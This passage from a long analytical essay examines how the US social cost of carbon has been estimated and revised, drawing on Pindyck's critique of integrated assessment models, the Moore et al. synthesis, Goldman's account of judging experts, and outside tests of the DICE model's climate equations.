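The fall in 2019 came instead from a change in policy. In 2017, President Trump disbanded the working group and directed agencies to follow 2003 guidance, which set default discount rates of 3 and 7 percent and focused on domestic effects. The science had hardly changed, and EPA used models and assumptions similar to the working group's. At 3 percent, counting only harm within the United States cut the SCC by about 85 percent. Raising the rate to 7 percent removed most of what remained.

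The geographic scope is an ethical and political choice, like the discount rate. Supporters of a worldwide figure argue that harm abroad also affects Americans, and that other countries are more likely to cut their emissions if the United States counts the harm it does to them. Opponents doubt that other countries will fully reciprocate, and want American rules to serve American interests.

President Biden restored the working group and its worldwide figures in 2021. In 2023, EPA published new estimates based on newer research and lower discount rates. At a 2.5 percent rate, the SCC rose 57 percent, from $89 to $140. Most of that increase reflects new science and methods, although some may come from discounting, because EPA also changed how the rate varies over time. Lowering the rate from 2.5 to 1.5 percent raised the SCC by a further factor of 2.7.

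News reports often compare only the headline figures. The journalist Lisa Friedman gives $42 under President Obama, less than $5 in Trump's first term and $190 under Biden. By rough arithmetic, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 percent accounts for the largest factor in the increase from $42 to $190, about 2.4. New methods account for a factor of about 1.6 and inflation for 1.2. Someone who saw only the headline figures could mistake the whole increase for a discovery that carbon does more than four times as much harm. Readers can calculate these factors only because the agencies published their discount rates.

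The new estimates were in use only briefly. The Institute for Policy Integrity's *How Updated Climate Damage Values and Discount Rates Will Affect Regulatory Analysis* noted that it was unclear whether agencies other than EPA would adopt them. On January 20, 2025, Trump disbanded the working group again and withdrew its estimates through Executive Order 14154. In May, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, wrote in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025) that the government no longer maintains a uniform estimate, and that agencies will need to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. When they must, they are to follow the 2003 guidance as far as the law allows. No court is known to have set his memo aside.

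Clark's reason is that the uncertainties are too great and that a dollar figure would mislead the public. One of the eight uncertainties he lists is whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, which climate scientists do not regard as an open question. Others, such as future economic growth and the discount rate, are real, but uncertainty about a harm does not make it zero. An agency that leaves climate damage out when it compares dollar costs with dollar benefits gives those future losses no weight in the comparison, as if it had chosen an extremely high discount rate.

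In February 2026, EPA also rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and the vehicle emission standards that depended on it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), EPA concluded that the law gives it no authority to set vehicle standards to address global climate change. EPA's cost-benefit analysis found a net gain from the repeal in three of four scenarios but, unlike its 2024 analyses, did not estimate the health effects of other air pollutants. Opponents have sued, and the law firm Davis Polk expects the case to reach the Supreme Court. If EPA loses, it may have to regulate vehicle emissions again, but that would not by itself restore an official SCC, because Clark's guidance is a separate policy.

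## Whether the results only restate the assumptions

A reader could conclude from the changes in the official US figure that an IAM's results only restate its users' assumptions. This criticism can mean that the results follow logically from the inputs, that they depend mainly on a few disputed inputs, or that a modeler can choose inputs to get the result she wants. A weather model is a useful comparison for each of these separate claims, because its forecasts also follow from its inputs and most people trust them anyway.

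### Three meanings of the charge

Every computer model's output follows from its equations and inputs. A weather model, for example, uses today's pressure, temperature and humidity to calculate tomorrow's rain. We still learn something from the forecast, because nobody could work it out just by looking at the readings.

IAMs also produce results that are hard to predict. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai 2025) describes a version of DICE that Cai and his colleagues extended with random shocks to economic growth and a climate tipping point that might arrive at any time. Either addition alone raised the SCC, but the two together did not raise it further. The SCC also fell sharply as soon as the tipping point had passed, because cutting emissions could no longer prevent the resulting damage, most of which was still to come. Economists can explain both results afterwards,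 but few would have predicted them from the inputs.

A deduction can also depend on assumptions that nobody meant to make. Early versions of DICE moved forward ten years at a time. According to Cai, this raised the optimal carbon tax by up to about 50 percent compared with a version that used yearly steps. Modelers used the ten-year step to make computation easier, not because of any view about the climate or the economy, but a government that adopted the model's tax would have set a higher rate because of it.

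Heavy dependence on a few inputs is not a fault in itself either. Small errors in today's weather measurements grow until a forecast for a day several weeks ahead is worthless. Pindyck points out that atmospheric scientists have learned a great deal about weather and still don't claim to forecast next month's. But meteorologists can measure their inputs and know roughly how far ahead their forecasts stop being useful. The inputs that matter most to the SCC include the pure rate of time preference, which no instrument measures, and the damage from temperatures that no economy has experienced.

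IAMs compare least favorably with weather forecasting in how easily someone can choose inputs to get a desired result. A forecaster who wanted sunshine for a festival could alter a humidity reading, but readings from neighboring stations would conflict with it, and the weather on the day would show that the forecast was wrong. Someone who wants a low SCC can choose a high discount rate, and nothing that happens in their lifetime will show that the choice was wrong.

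Outsiders can catch some errors in IAMs, mostly in the physics. Cai cites Folini and colleagues, who compared the climate equations in the 2016 version of DICE with comprehensive climate models and found the equations badly calibrated. DICE-2023 uses different climate equations. Damages and ethics are harder to check. *Evolution of Assessments of the Economics of Global Warming*, a study of how DICE changed between 1992 and 2017, acknowledges that researchers cannot use standard statistical tests on IAMs because the models lack a probabilistic structure.

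### Pindyck's argument

Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, asked what the models tell us about policy and answered, "Very little." He called them close to useless as tools for policy analysis, and in 2015 he wrote that this had been generous. His argument runs as follows:

1. Modelers have to choose some inputs, such as the discount rate and the form of the damage function, that neither theory nor data can settle.
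2. These choices have huge effects on the results.
3. Readers have no good way to check the choices. An IAM has many equations, which are hard to judge one by one and harder to judge as a system.
4. A modeler can therefore obtain almost any result, and the computer model gives what is really a personal opinion "a veneer of scientific legitimacy".

Pindyck compares this with the debate over *The Limits to Growth* in the 1970s. Jay Forrester and others had built computer models in which the world ran out of resources and its economy declined. The equations ignored that rising prices lead people to use less of a scarce material and look for substitutes, but the public trusted the results partly because producing them required a computer. Pindyck thinks better of IAMs, since their builders try to use real climate science and economics. He also values the early IAMs as teaching devices. He thinks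 a model can help an economist tell a logically consistent story even if it can't supply the numbers in it.

The second step is correct, as the thirteenfold effect of the discount rate in DICE showed. The first step is too sweeping. People who set the discount rate give reasons for it, so the rate is disputed rather than arbitrary. Pindyck also complained that uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide had grown over the previous decade. That complaint is now out of date, as Cai reports that in 2021 the IPCC put the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at between 2.5 and 4 °C. On damages, Pindyck's first step holds well for high temperatures but less well for moderate ones.

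The last step describes what a modeler could do, without showing that any modeler has done it. It is also weakest for his main example, the discount rate, because anyone who sees a rate of 1 percent next to a high SCC knows why the SCC is high. A modeler who wanted to mislead would do better to change something few readers check, such as the length of the time step or the curvature of the damage function. The charge of a false scientific veneer therefore applies mainly to the less visible parts of a model.

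Pindyck goes further, saying there is "hardly any need for a model". He argues that choosing a discount rate more or less determines the SCC, and that using DICE instead of PAGE changes the answer only a little. His evidence is that Nordhaus got $11 a ton in 2011 with a fairly high rate, while the Stern Review's policies implied more than $200 with a low one. But without running a model, nobody could know that a high rate gives $11 rather than $110. Nordhaus continued to take his rate from markets in DICE-2023, but its figure for 2020 is $53. Falling interest rates account for some of the increase, but he had also changed the damages and the climate equations.

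Other economists also think the choice of model matters. *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Metcalf and Stock 2017) describes the differences among DICE, PAGE and FUND as striking. *Integrated assessment of climate change* (Weyant 2014) found that results varied by up to a factor of ten between models, and by up to the same factor between plausible inputs to a single model. In a 2009 study that Metcalf and Stock cite, the US National Research Council gave SCC estimates from $1 to $100 a ton. Lowering the discount rate from 4.5 to 1.5 percent multiplied the SCC by ten, but so did assuming higher damages at a fixed discount rate.

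### Random draws from unknown distributions

Modelers often respond to uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation. They give each uncertain input a range of values with probabilities attached, then run the model thousands of times, each time drawing the inputs at random according to those probabilities. The output is a spread of results instead of a single figure.

The US working group that set the official SCC did this on a large scale. According to Metcalf and Stock, it ran three models on five scenarios for growth, population and emissions, with 10,000 random draws of the climate's sensitivity for each combination, or 150,000 runs at each discount rate. The group then pooled the runs with equal weight. In the 2016 update, the average for a ton emitted in 2020 was $42 at a 3 percent discount rate, and 5 percent of the runs gave more than $123 (both in 2007 dollars). The group used equal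 weights to avoid taking a position on which model or scenario was better, so the 5 percent is not an estimate of the probability that the SCC is above $123. If the group had left out FUND, the model with the lowest damages, the average would have been higher.

Pindyck has two objections to such simulations. The first concerns *parameter uncertainty*, which means not knowing the right number to put into an equation. Nobody knows the right probabilities for the inputs, and distributions that look alike can give different answers. In earlier work he took three plausible distributions for future warming, gave them the same average and variance, and found that they implied very different amounts that society should pay to avoid the warming. The second objection concerns *structural uncertainty*, which means not knowing the right equation. Varying the coefficient in a damage function that rises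 with the square of temperature cannot show that the damage really rises with the cube.

A small calculation shows how the two interact. Suppose one analyst thinks warming of 2 °C and 4 °C are equally likely, and another thinks there is a 90 percent chance of 2.67 °C and a 10 percent chance of 6 °C. Both distributions have an average of 3 °C and the same variance. The table gives each analyst's expected loss of output under the three damage curves compared earlier.

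| Damage curve | Loss at exactly 3 °C | 2 °C or 4 °C | 2.67 °C or 6 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE (square) | 3.1% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Cubic | 3.1% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Weitzman | 2.9% | 4.9% | 6.8% |

With the DICE curve, the two analysts get the same answer, because the average of a square depends only on the mean and the variance. A modeler who tried both distributions in DICE could report that the choice between them didn't affect the expected loss, but with Weitzman's curve it changes the loss by almost two percent of world output. So a result can look robust in a simulation because the simulation never varied the equation that produced it.

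The table doesn't quite support Pindyck's conclusion that running a Monte Carlo simulation on arbitrary distributions and an arbitrary function teaches us nothing. With all three curves and both distributions, the expected loss is higher than the loss at exactly 3 °C, because damage rises faster than temperature. Someone who runs a model only with central values will therefore underestimate the expected damage, and she can know this without knowing the right distribution. But the simulation can't give her a trustworthy figure for the size of the error.

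Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018) quotes Pindyck as preferring a simple sensitivity analysis, in which the modeler changes one key input at a time and shows the effect. The DICE paper's table of the social cost of carbon at five discount rates is an example. A regulator can't learn from the table how likely each figure is, but it isn't presented as showing that.

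Other critics have used uncertainty against both sides of the policy debate. *Climate Models as Economic Guides*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, found that counting all the uncertainties in the Stern Review made the cost of climate damage too uncertain to support any conclusion about how urgently to act. It says the same of Nordhaus's case for acting more slowly. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims that a model has proved how fast to act. But a government still has to choose a pace, and a wide range of possible damage favors neither waiting nor hurrying.

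### The replies from Metcalf, Stock and Weyant

Metcalf and Stock accept most of what Pindyck says about uncertainty, and they don't expect agreement soon on damages, catastrophes or the discount rate. They defend the models by arguing that regulators need some number, and that zero is the only value everyone who has studied the question thinks is wrong.

Before the US government had an official figure for the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide, its agencies chose their own. In 2006, the agency that sets fuel economy standards counted the benefit of lower emissions as zero because it considered the published estimates too uncertain. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2008, saying that the value was "certainly not zero". The agency then proposed $7 a ton, the average of a worldwide estimate of $14 and a domestic estimate of zero. A few months later it recommended $33 for worldwide harm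 and $2 for domestic harm. In the same year, the EPA used worldwide values of $40 and $68. Both agencies took their newer estimates from the same work by Richard Tol, but the fuel economy agency averaged all 125 estimates in his survey, while the EPA used only the more recent studies and separated them by discount rate.

This history is a good answer to the claim that models give their users too much freedom. Officials without an agreed procedure had at least as much freedom, and outsiders had more trouble seeing how they used it. But this history doesn't show that the models were right. The estimates in Tol's survey came largely from IAMs, so the agencies were already choosing among model results, though less systematically.

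Metcalf and Stock propose treating the SCC as a process that produces updated estimates, not as a fixed number. They judge any method by whether it uses the best available science and quantifies its uncertainty, whether outsiders can understand and repeat it, whether experts review and update it, whether it helps guide future research, and whether it can withstand legal challenges and political pressure. They think the working group did fairly well by these criteria, and better than the alternatives, including Pindyck's proposal to ask experts directly. But a procedure can be transparent and replicable and still rest on a damage function that nobody can confirm. The criteria mostly concern whether a figure was reached in a fair and orderly way, which may be enough for a court or a legislature but not for someone who wants to know what a ton of carbon really costs.

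They also predicted that new research would substantially narrow the range of damage estimates. Researchers now have much better evidence on deaths and harvests, but estimates of total global damage have spread further apart since 2017, with the highest, from Bilal and Känzig, at $1,056 a ton.

John Weyant defends the models differently, valuing them less for their numbers than for identifying which factors drive the results and which policies do well under many assumptions. He adds in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change* (2017) that much of the uncertainty comes from gaps in scientific understanding, not from how modelers build or use the models. This is probably true, and it clears the modelers of doing bad work. It helps a regulator less, because a better model cannot supply the missing science, and Pindyck could accept Weyant's whole defense and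 still object to the $53 figure for that reason.

### What explains the differences between estimates

Published estimates can be used to test the claims that Pindyck's critics and defenders make about which inputs matter. Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, searched 2,839 abstracts and found 147 studies from 2000 to 2020 with original estimates of the SCC. They collected 1,823 estimates from these studies and recorded 31 features of each, such as its discount rate and whether warming could slow economic growth in the underlying model.

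They gave each study equal weight and dropped the top and bottom 0.1 percent of values. For emissions around 2020, they found a median of $39 a ton and a mean of $132. The mean is much higher because a minority of the estimates are very high. These are more likely to come from models in which damage persists or reduces growth. The mean estimate has also risen, from $25 in studies published before 2008 to $168 in the most recent ones.

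Moore and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation each kind of choice accounts for.

| Choice | Share of explained variation |
|---|---|
| Discounting | 25% |
| Which model, and uncertainty about the model | 24% |
| Whether damage reduces growth | 13% |
| Climate and carbon cycle | 7% |
| Numbers in the damage function | 6% |
| Whether market goods can replace nature and other nonmarket goods | 5% |
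| Learning over time | 5% |
| Uncertainty about the economy | 5% |
| How fast the value of an extra dollar falls (η) | 4% |
| Extra weight for losses of poor people | 3% |

The discount rate is the largest single source of variation, as Pindyck would expect, but it accounts for only a quarter of it, and the choice of model matters almost as much. The claim that the result depends on a few contested inputs is therefore wrong for the literature as a whole, where it depends on about ten. This helps the modelers less than it might seem to, because many of the other choices concern the form of the equations. A Monte Carlo simulation of a single model does not vary the form of its equations, and readers will find these choices harder to spot than a discount rate.

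The shares measure variation within studies, so they depend on what researchers decided to vary. Giving extra weight to poor people's losses more than doubles the SCC on average in studies that try it, but it accounts for only 3 percent of the variation, probably because few studies try it. If every modeler made the same assumption, its share would be zero, however much the result depended on it.

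In 2022, Moore and colleagues also sent a survey to 176 researchers who had written these studies. They received 68 responses, 48 of them complete. More than four fifths of the respondents thought the published estimates were too low. On average, they estimated the SCC in the literature at $60 and the true SCC at $142. They attributed about two thirds of the gap to features missing from the models, such as tipping points and lasting damage to growth, and most of the rest to the damage function and discounting.

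To see what the literature would look like if it followed these views, Moore and colleagues used a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees:

1. The computer built 500 trees. Each repeatedly divided a random sample of the published estimates into two groups, using whichever of ten randomly chosen features separated them best. After discarding the poorly formed trees, Moore and colleagues kept 403.
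2. They drew about 1,800 combinations of model features and discount rates, in proportions that matched expert opinion. The discount rates came from the survey by Drupp and colleagues, with an average of 2.3 percent instead of the literature's 3.4.
3. For each combination, they followed every tree to the group of published estimates that fitted it most closely.
4. They pooled all these estimates into one new distribution.

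The resulting SCC has a mean of $283 a ton and a median of $185, and 90 percent of the distribution lies between $32 and $874. As a check, Moore and colleagues entered the features of an older version of DICE, for which Nordhaus had published an estimate of $43. Half of the trees' estimates were between $25 and $71.

The mean rose from $132 to $283 because Moore and colleagues gave more weight to existing estimates whose assumptions the experts prefer, not because they discovered something about the climate. If the experts are wrong about which features improve a model, the new mean is wrong too. Many of the experts had published papers that add such features to a simpler model, so it would be surprising if they thought the additions made it worse. Moore and colleagues found no sign that people with particular views were more likely to respond, but that doesn't rule out a bias shared by the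 whole field.

The method of reweighting also makes a large difference. When Moore and colleagues combined the same expert opinions using a regression instead of a random forest, the mean was $633. The experts' own best estimate was $142, half of what the forest gives. Moore and colleagues explain that the experts had also underestimated the published mean by about half, so the experts and the forest each roughly doubled the figure they started from, an agreement they find striking. But the same survey supplied both the experts' SCC estimates and the views on model structure that went into the forest, so the two results are not independent.

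Most of the 147 studies change one or two features of a simpler model. Moore and colleagues cite an exception by Hänsel and colleagues from 2020. *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets* updated several components of DICE together and found that the best policy allowed less warming than in Nordhaus's version. Defenders can fairly say this shows that the framework is not inherently biased toward weak policy and that its results change with new evidence. Critics can reply that the inputs again determined the optimum. Both are right, so the value of the new result depends on how good the evidence was for each change. Climate scientists can judge that evidence for the physical components, but a newer discount rate is not necessarily a better one.

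### Why DICE and the EPA nearly agree

At a 2 percent discount rate, DICE-2023 puts the social cost of carbon for 2020 at $170 a ton, and the EPA's 2023 estimate is about $190. The two estimates are within 12 percent of each other, although the teams used different equations. Pindyck could cite this as evidence that the discount rate determines nearly all of the result, while a defender of the models could argue that it shows the result does not depend on who builds the model.

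Much of the result depends on more than the discount rate, since estimates of the SCC differ even at the same rate. At 2.5 percent, the EPA's 2023 figure was 57 percent above the working group's. Using Howard and Sterner's damage estimate in DICE multiplied the SCC by 2.5, with the ethical parameters unchanged.

Shared sources are a better explanation for agreement among older estimates. Weyant reports a count of 27 independent studies of the SCC up to 2012. Of these, 19 used some version of DICE, PAGE or FUND, and most of the other eight simplified or extended one of those three, so agreement among the studies adds little independent support. The EPA's 2023 estimates rely less on the old models, but they share some of their evidence with DICE because both teams read much the same research on damages. Barrage and Nordhaus also had the draft EPA figures when they wrote their paper. There is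 no sign that they adjusted DICE to match, but the agreement would be stronger evidence if neither team had seen the other's results.

For the agreement to count as robustness, the parts should agree as well as the totals, and the comparison with GIVE showed that they don't. Without tipping points and the judgmental adjustment, for which GIVE has no separate terms, DICE would give very roughly $90 at a 2 percent rate, about half of GIVE's $185. The estimates therefore differ by about a factor of two for the damage that both models are meant to measure from published studies.

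The agreement between the totals is therefore weak evidence that either is right. A regulator who has already chosen a 2 percent discount rate does have some reason to regard a figure near $180 as ordinary among current models. But if Barrage and Nordhaus had set their adjustment at 2 percent of output instead of half a percent, which no data would have ruled out, the DICE figure would have been well over $200 and the totals would not have agreed.

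## Track records and outside checks of the model builders

A regulator who cannot tell whether a model's inputs are right can still ask whether the people who chose them are trustworthy, as patients do with doctors whose reasoning they mostly cannot follow. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between specialists who disagree, and his answer can be applied to the builders of IAMs.

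An expert in Goldman's sense holds many more true beliefs about a subject than most people do, and can use them to answer new questions. Knowing slightly more than everyone else is not enough if everyone else is badly wrong. Goldman also distinguishes a field's main questions from secondary ones, such as what the evidence is and what leading researchers think of it. Someone who has mastered only the secondary questions is an expert in a weak sense.

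The builders of IAMs are clearly experts in the weak sense. Nordhaus and Moffat, for example, knew the damage literature well enough to correct Tol's survey of it. To be experts in the strong sense, the modelers would have to be right about what a ton of carbon costs, or at least much closer than other informed people. The best evidence of that would be a record of doing better than specialists in single fields on past questions that spanned several fields and whose answers are now known.

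Such evidence is scarce, so a novice also has to look at other signs. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

### Arguments, credentials and interests

A novice usually cannot judge the premises of an expert's argument, but she can watch experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns against relying on quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can give them too.

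By this standard, Nordhaus did fairly well. He answered Weitzman's dismal theorem by disputing a particular step, and he used the wrinkle experiment to answer Stern's discount rate. Barrage and Nordhaus also thank critics including Pindyck, Howard and Sterner for their comments, so people who disagreed with them had a chance to object. Nordhaus did worse on tipping points, where Lenton objected that Nordhaus had misread Lenton's survey.

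Goldman's novice is a layperson, but on a question that spans several fields, almost everyone is a novice about part of the argument. A climatologist can follow the dispute over ice sheets but must rely on others to judge the one over discounting, and an economist is in the opposite position. Neither can easily tell whether a modeler left an objection unanswered because it had no answer or because it came from a field the modeler does not read.

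Credentials have a similar limit. According to Goldman, a degree or professional post shows that established members of a field think someone has mastered its basic facts and methods. Universities mostly award both by discipline. Nordhaus's Yale professorship and Nobel prize are excellent evidence that he understood economic growth, a large part of DICE, but no profession examines people on the link between temperature and income.

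On financial interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavorable conclusions in 38 percent of the reports funded by nonprofit organizations but only 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Barrage and Nordhaus had no external funding for their paper and declared no conflicts of interest, although at least one of them disclosed other relationships that might be relevant. A bias shared by the whole field is probably a bigger worry here than money. Goldman considers such a bias more serious because outsiders have trouble detecting it and the field's members will confirm one another's views. Most cost-benefit modelers learned the same growth economics, so a reader who asks several of them whether growth will continue is likely to hear the same answer for the same reasons.

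### When agreement counts as evidence

Goldman uses probability theory to show when a second expert's agreement adds anything. Suppose that modeler X believes some claim. The strength of this as evidence is the ratio

P(X believes it, if it is true) / P(X believes it, if it is false)

If modeler Y agrees, the novice multiplies that ratio by another:

P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is true) / P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is false)

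If Y always copies X, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, so the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y follows X only 80 percent of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y would have had some chance of noticing X's mistake.

Suppose modelers are assessing whether a ton of carbon dioxide costs more than $100, and each is twice as likely to conclude that it does if the claim is true as if it is false. A novice who starts at 50 percent should move to 67 percent after hearing one modeler reach this conclusion, and to 89 percent after hearing three reach it independently. If the second and third took their damage function from the first and would have reached the same conclusion whether or not it was true, she should stay at 67 percent. By Weyant's count, most SCC studies used or adapted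 one of the same three models, which suggests that much of the literature is closer to the second case.

The IPCC has a larger version of this problem. Nappo's 2026 paper *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* examines how the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions uses scenarios from the detailed energy-system models. For the group's latest report, research teams submitted more than 2,000 global scenarios, and nearly 1,700 passed a basic check against historical emissions and energy data. These came from only about two dozen models, and some teams submitted far more than others. About 90 percent of the scenarios also assumed the same middle-of-the-road future for population and economic growth. Nappo concludes that the average scenario and the spread around it have no meaning as probabilities. If a team submits another hundred runs, the average moves toward its model,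 but that model is no more likely to be right.

Nappo thinks that agreement among the scenarios can sometimes be evidence. In every scenario that met the 1.5 °C target, emissions peaked by 2025. The teams had explored many ways of reaching the target, including delayed action, and had made partly different modeling choices without access to the full collection. If a later peak had been an easy option, one of them would probably have found it. This reasoning is sound to the extent that the models are independent, but it does not help with the social cost of carbon, because most of these models do not put a price on climate damage.

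### The one long track record

Goldman thinks an expert's past success may be a novice's best evidence. A novice who cannot judge an expert's answers today could not have judged the earlier ones when they were given, but Goldman replies that some answers become easy to check later. In 2001, only people with astronomical knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see for themselves.

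Barrage and Nordhaus check DICE's track record by comparing the 1992 version's projections for 2015 with the 2015 figures in DICE-2023, which they treat as historical data.

| Quantity in 2015 | DICE-1992 projection | DICE-2023 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in the air | 399 parts per million | 402 parts per million |
| Warming | 1.17 °C | 1.15 °C |
| Industrial emissions | 42.3 billion tons | 36.5 billion tons |
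| World output (2019 dollars) | $41.9 trillion | $118.3 trillion |

They call the projections for carbon dioxide and temperature "remarkably reliable" and the one for emissions middling. They write that the history of the output projections is "a complete disaster". The modelers deserve some credit for honesty in publishing such harsh criticism of their own work.

Much of the gap in output comes from a change of measure. The 1992 version converted other currencies into dollars at market exchange rates, while later versions adjust for what money buys in each country, which makes poorer economies look larger. But the modelers also expected too little growth. Between 2015 and 2100, output grows by about 1.1 percent a year in the 1992 version and 2.2 percent in DICE-2023. Comparing growth rates removes most of the effect of the exchange rates. Barrage and Nordhaus blame the stagnationist views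 of the 1980s, citing *The Limits to Growth* as an example. Nordhaus had attacked Forrester's world model long before, yet DICE began with a growth forecast that he later considered much too pessimistic.

The temperature projection was close despite the error in output because emissions are output multiplied by carbon intensity. The 1992 projections imply about 1 ton of carbon dioxide per $1,000 of output in 2015, compared with 0.31 tons in DICE-2023. The high intensity largely canceled the low output, as one would expect if much of the gap came from a difference in units, and emissions were only 16 percent too high. The close match on temperature is therefore no evidence that the modelers could predict growth, which matters a great deal for the SCC because it determines both how much output warming can damage and how heavily the model discounts the loss.

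Nobody can score the damage estimates in this way. According to the damage function in DICE-2023, the warming of 2015 cost the world a little under half a percent of output, or about $0.5 trillion. To check that figure, an economist would need to know what output would have been without the warming, and the 1992 projection missed actual output by more than a hundred times that amount. The SCC is even harder to check because it adds up losses over centuries and weights them by a pure rate of time preference that no event can confirm. Nobody will ever be able to observe what a ton emitted in 1992 cost. The track record supports the modelers' treatment of the physics over about two decades, the part of their work where they could rely most on other specialists.

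### From $18 to $61

We have no true value of the social cost of carbon to compare estimates with, so we can only ask whether successive estimates look like the work of people who are learning. Barrage and Nordhaus say the rise from $18 in the 1992 model to $61 in DICE-2023 illustrates "evolving scientific understanding", and they leave it to future research to determine how much each cause contributed.

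Some of the changes reflect learning more clearly than others. The modelers learned that their growth forecast had been too low and corrected it, and each degree of warming does more damage to a larger economy. The tipping-point study gave them new, if disputed, evidence on damages. But they lowered the average discount rate from 4.2 to 3.9 percent between the 2016 and 2023 versions because market interest rates had fallen, not because they understood the economy better. They also raised the adjustment for omitted harms, which is based on judgment, and the higher figure isn't necessarily more accurate.

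The direction of the revisions is also informative, because if modelers used everything they knew each time, new evidence should lower their estimates about as often as it raised them. A long run of increases suggests that they could have predicted some of the rise. DICE alone has too few versions to show such a pattern reliably, but the average published estimate in the collection by Moore and colleagues also rose over time. Changing fashions in what researchers choose to model could also produce that trend.

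The modelers' revisions have stayed within the uncertainty they admitted, which counts in their favor. In 2017 Nordhaus gave a range of $6 to $93 for the best carbon tax, which includes the $53 he recommended six years later. But a revised estimate is unlikely to fall outside a range that wide, and a regulator who had used his best estimate from 2017, $30, would have charged polluters little more than half of the later figure.

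The projections for 2100 have not steadily converged either. Barrage and Nordhaus list warming under current policies of 3.28 °C in the 1992 version, 4.49 °C in the 2016 version and 3.97 °C in DICE-2023 (their main results give 3.8 °C for DICE-2023). Some of the change came from faults in the climate equations, which other researchers found by testing the equations separately from the rest of the model.

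### Testing the climate equations

Simon Dietz, the economist who led the tipping-point study, also worked on one of these tests, *Are economists getting climate dynamics right and does it matter?* (Dietz, van der Ploeg and colleagues, 2020). The researchers compared six economic models, including DICE, PAGE and FUND, with 256 climate models, which they made by pairing simplified versions of 16 carbon-cycle models with 16 models of the atmosphere and ocean. They simulated the release of 100 billion tons of carbon at once in every model, about ten years of fossil-fuel emissions, and tracked the temperature.

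In the climate models, the temperature peaked after around ten years and then stayed up. The peak took 55 years in the 2013 version of DICE, 68 in PAGE, 128 in FUND and 180 in the 2016 version of DICE. Nordhaus's update therefore moved DICE further from climate science on this test, which shows that a newer version is not necessarily better.

The delay matters because of discounting. At 3.9 percent a year, a dollar of harm counts for 68 cents if it comes ten years after the emission and for a tenth of a cent if it comes after 180 years. Temperatures in the models do rise before the peak, so the effect on total discounted harm is much smaller than this, but Dietz and colleagues found that the delay made carbon prices too low and too sensitive to the discount rate. In a second test, the oceans and forests in most of the economic models absorbed more carbon each year as it built up in the air,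 while those in the climate scientists' model absorbed less. This error also made carbon prices too low.

Folini, Kübler and colleagues (2022), in *The climate in climate economics*, went further and repaired the 2016 version of DICE. Doris Folini is a climate scientist, and her three co-authors work in economics and finance. They used four tests that are standard in climate science:

1. They released 100 billion tons of carbon and set the carbon-cycle parameters so that the right share remained in the air over time.
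2. They quadrupled the carbon dioxide in the air at once and set the temperature parameters to match the warming in large climate models.
3. They raised carbon dioxide by 1 percent a year until it doubled, after 70 years, and checked the warming at that point.
4. They checked the repaired equations against simulations of the historical period and of several possible futures.

Folini and colleagues confirmed that DICE-2016 left too much carbon in the air and warmed too slowly in response. Under existing policy, the two errors partly canceled out and the model's temperatures were within the range that climate scientists consider plausible, so someone who checked only that result would have missed both errors. Under the optimal policy, the errors no longer canceled out, and the temperatures fell outside that range.

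Dietz and colleagues had recommended replacing the climate equations in economic models. Folini and colleagues disagreed, because they could match the climate models by changing only the parameters. With the same economic inputs, their repaired model gave nearly the same social cost of carbon as the original DICE-2016, but about one degree less long-run warming and a much weaker response to the discount rate. The discount rate had therefore seemed too important in DICE-2016, partly because of a mistake in the physics.

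This outside check worked well. Climate scientists had agreed on benchmarks, and other researchers could apply them to a public model. Barrage and Nordhaus have since replaced the model's carbon cycle. Dietz and colleagues say that the climate errors are easy to fix but the problems with damages are not.

But climate equations that a specialist approves can still produce very different values for the SCC. Folini and colleagues also matched DICE to individual climate models that respond unusually strongly or weakly, all of them within the range that climate scientists accept. With a damage function that rises with the square of temperature, the SCC differed by a factor of four among these versions, even with the same discount rate and emissions.

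Suppose, as a rough example, that one climate model produces twice as much warming as another from the same emissions. An extra ton of emissions then causes twice as much extra warming, in a world that has already warmed twice as much. If damage rises with the square of warming, each further fraction of a degree also does twice as much harm, so the ton does four times as much harm in total. The factor would be two if damage rose in a straight line and eight if it rose with the cube of warming. The effect of a disagreement among climate scientists on the dollar estimate therefore depends on the shape of the damage function, which climate scientists have no special ability to judge.

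### Who certifies the joins

*Valuing Climate Damages* (2017), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, advises the government to split the calculation into four modules: population, output and emissions; the climate; damages; and discounting. Experts in the relevant discipline would develop each module, an approach the committee called "unbundling" the estimate. The committee wanted modelers to state which features rest on evidence and which on judgment, and to release their code. It recommended updating the estimate about every five years, with peer review, public comment and a regular review by an independent scientific panel.

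The climate equations are a good argument for this plan, since specialists would probably have rejected a module in which warming peaked after 180 years. But the committee recognized that people who work on separate modules may neglect the feedbacks between them. It suggested, for example, that government analysts consult economists about income and demographers about population, and include a correlation between income and population if either group thought it important. Income affects how many children people have, and the number of workers affects income, so the correlation falls only partly within each group's expertise.

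We use "join" to mean an equation or assumption that turns one field's results into another field's inputs. The damage function is the most important join in DICE. The National Academies committee made damages a module, but doing so does not create a profession responsible for it. In the body of its report, the committee claims only that each module has its own specialized expertise "to some extent". A damages module needs agronomists, epidemiologists and economists, and somebody has to add up their results, so estimating damages is itself a composite question.

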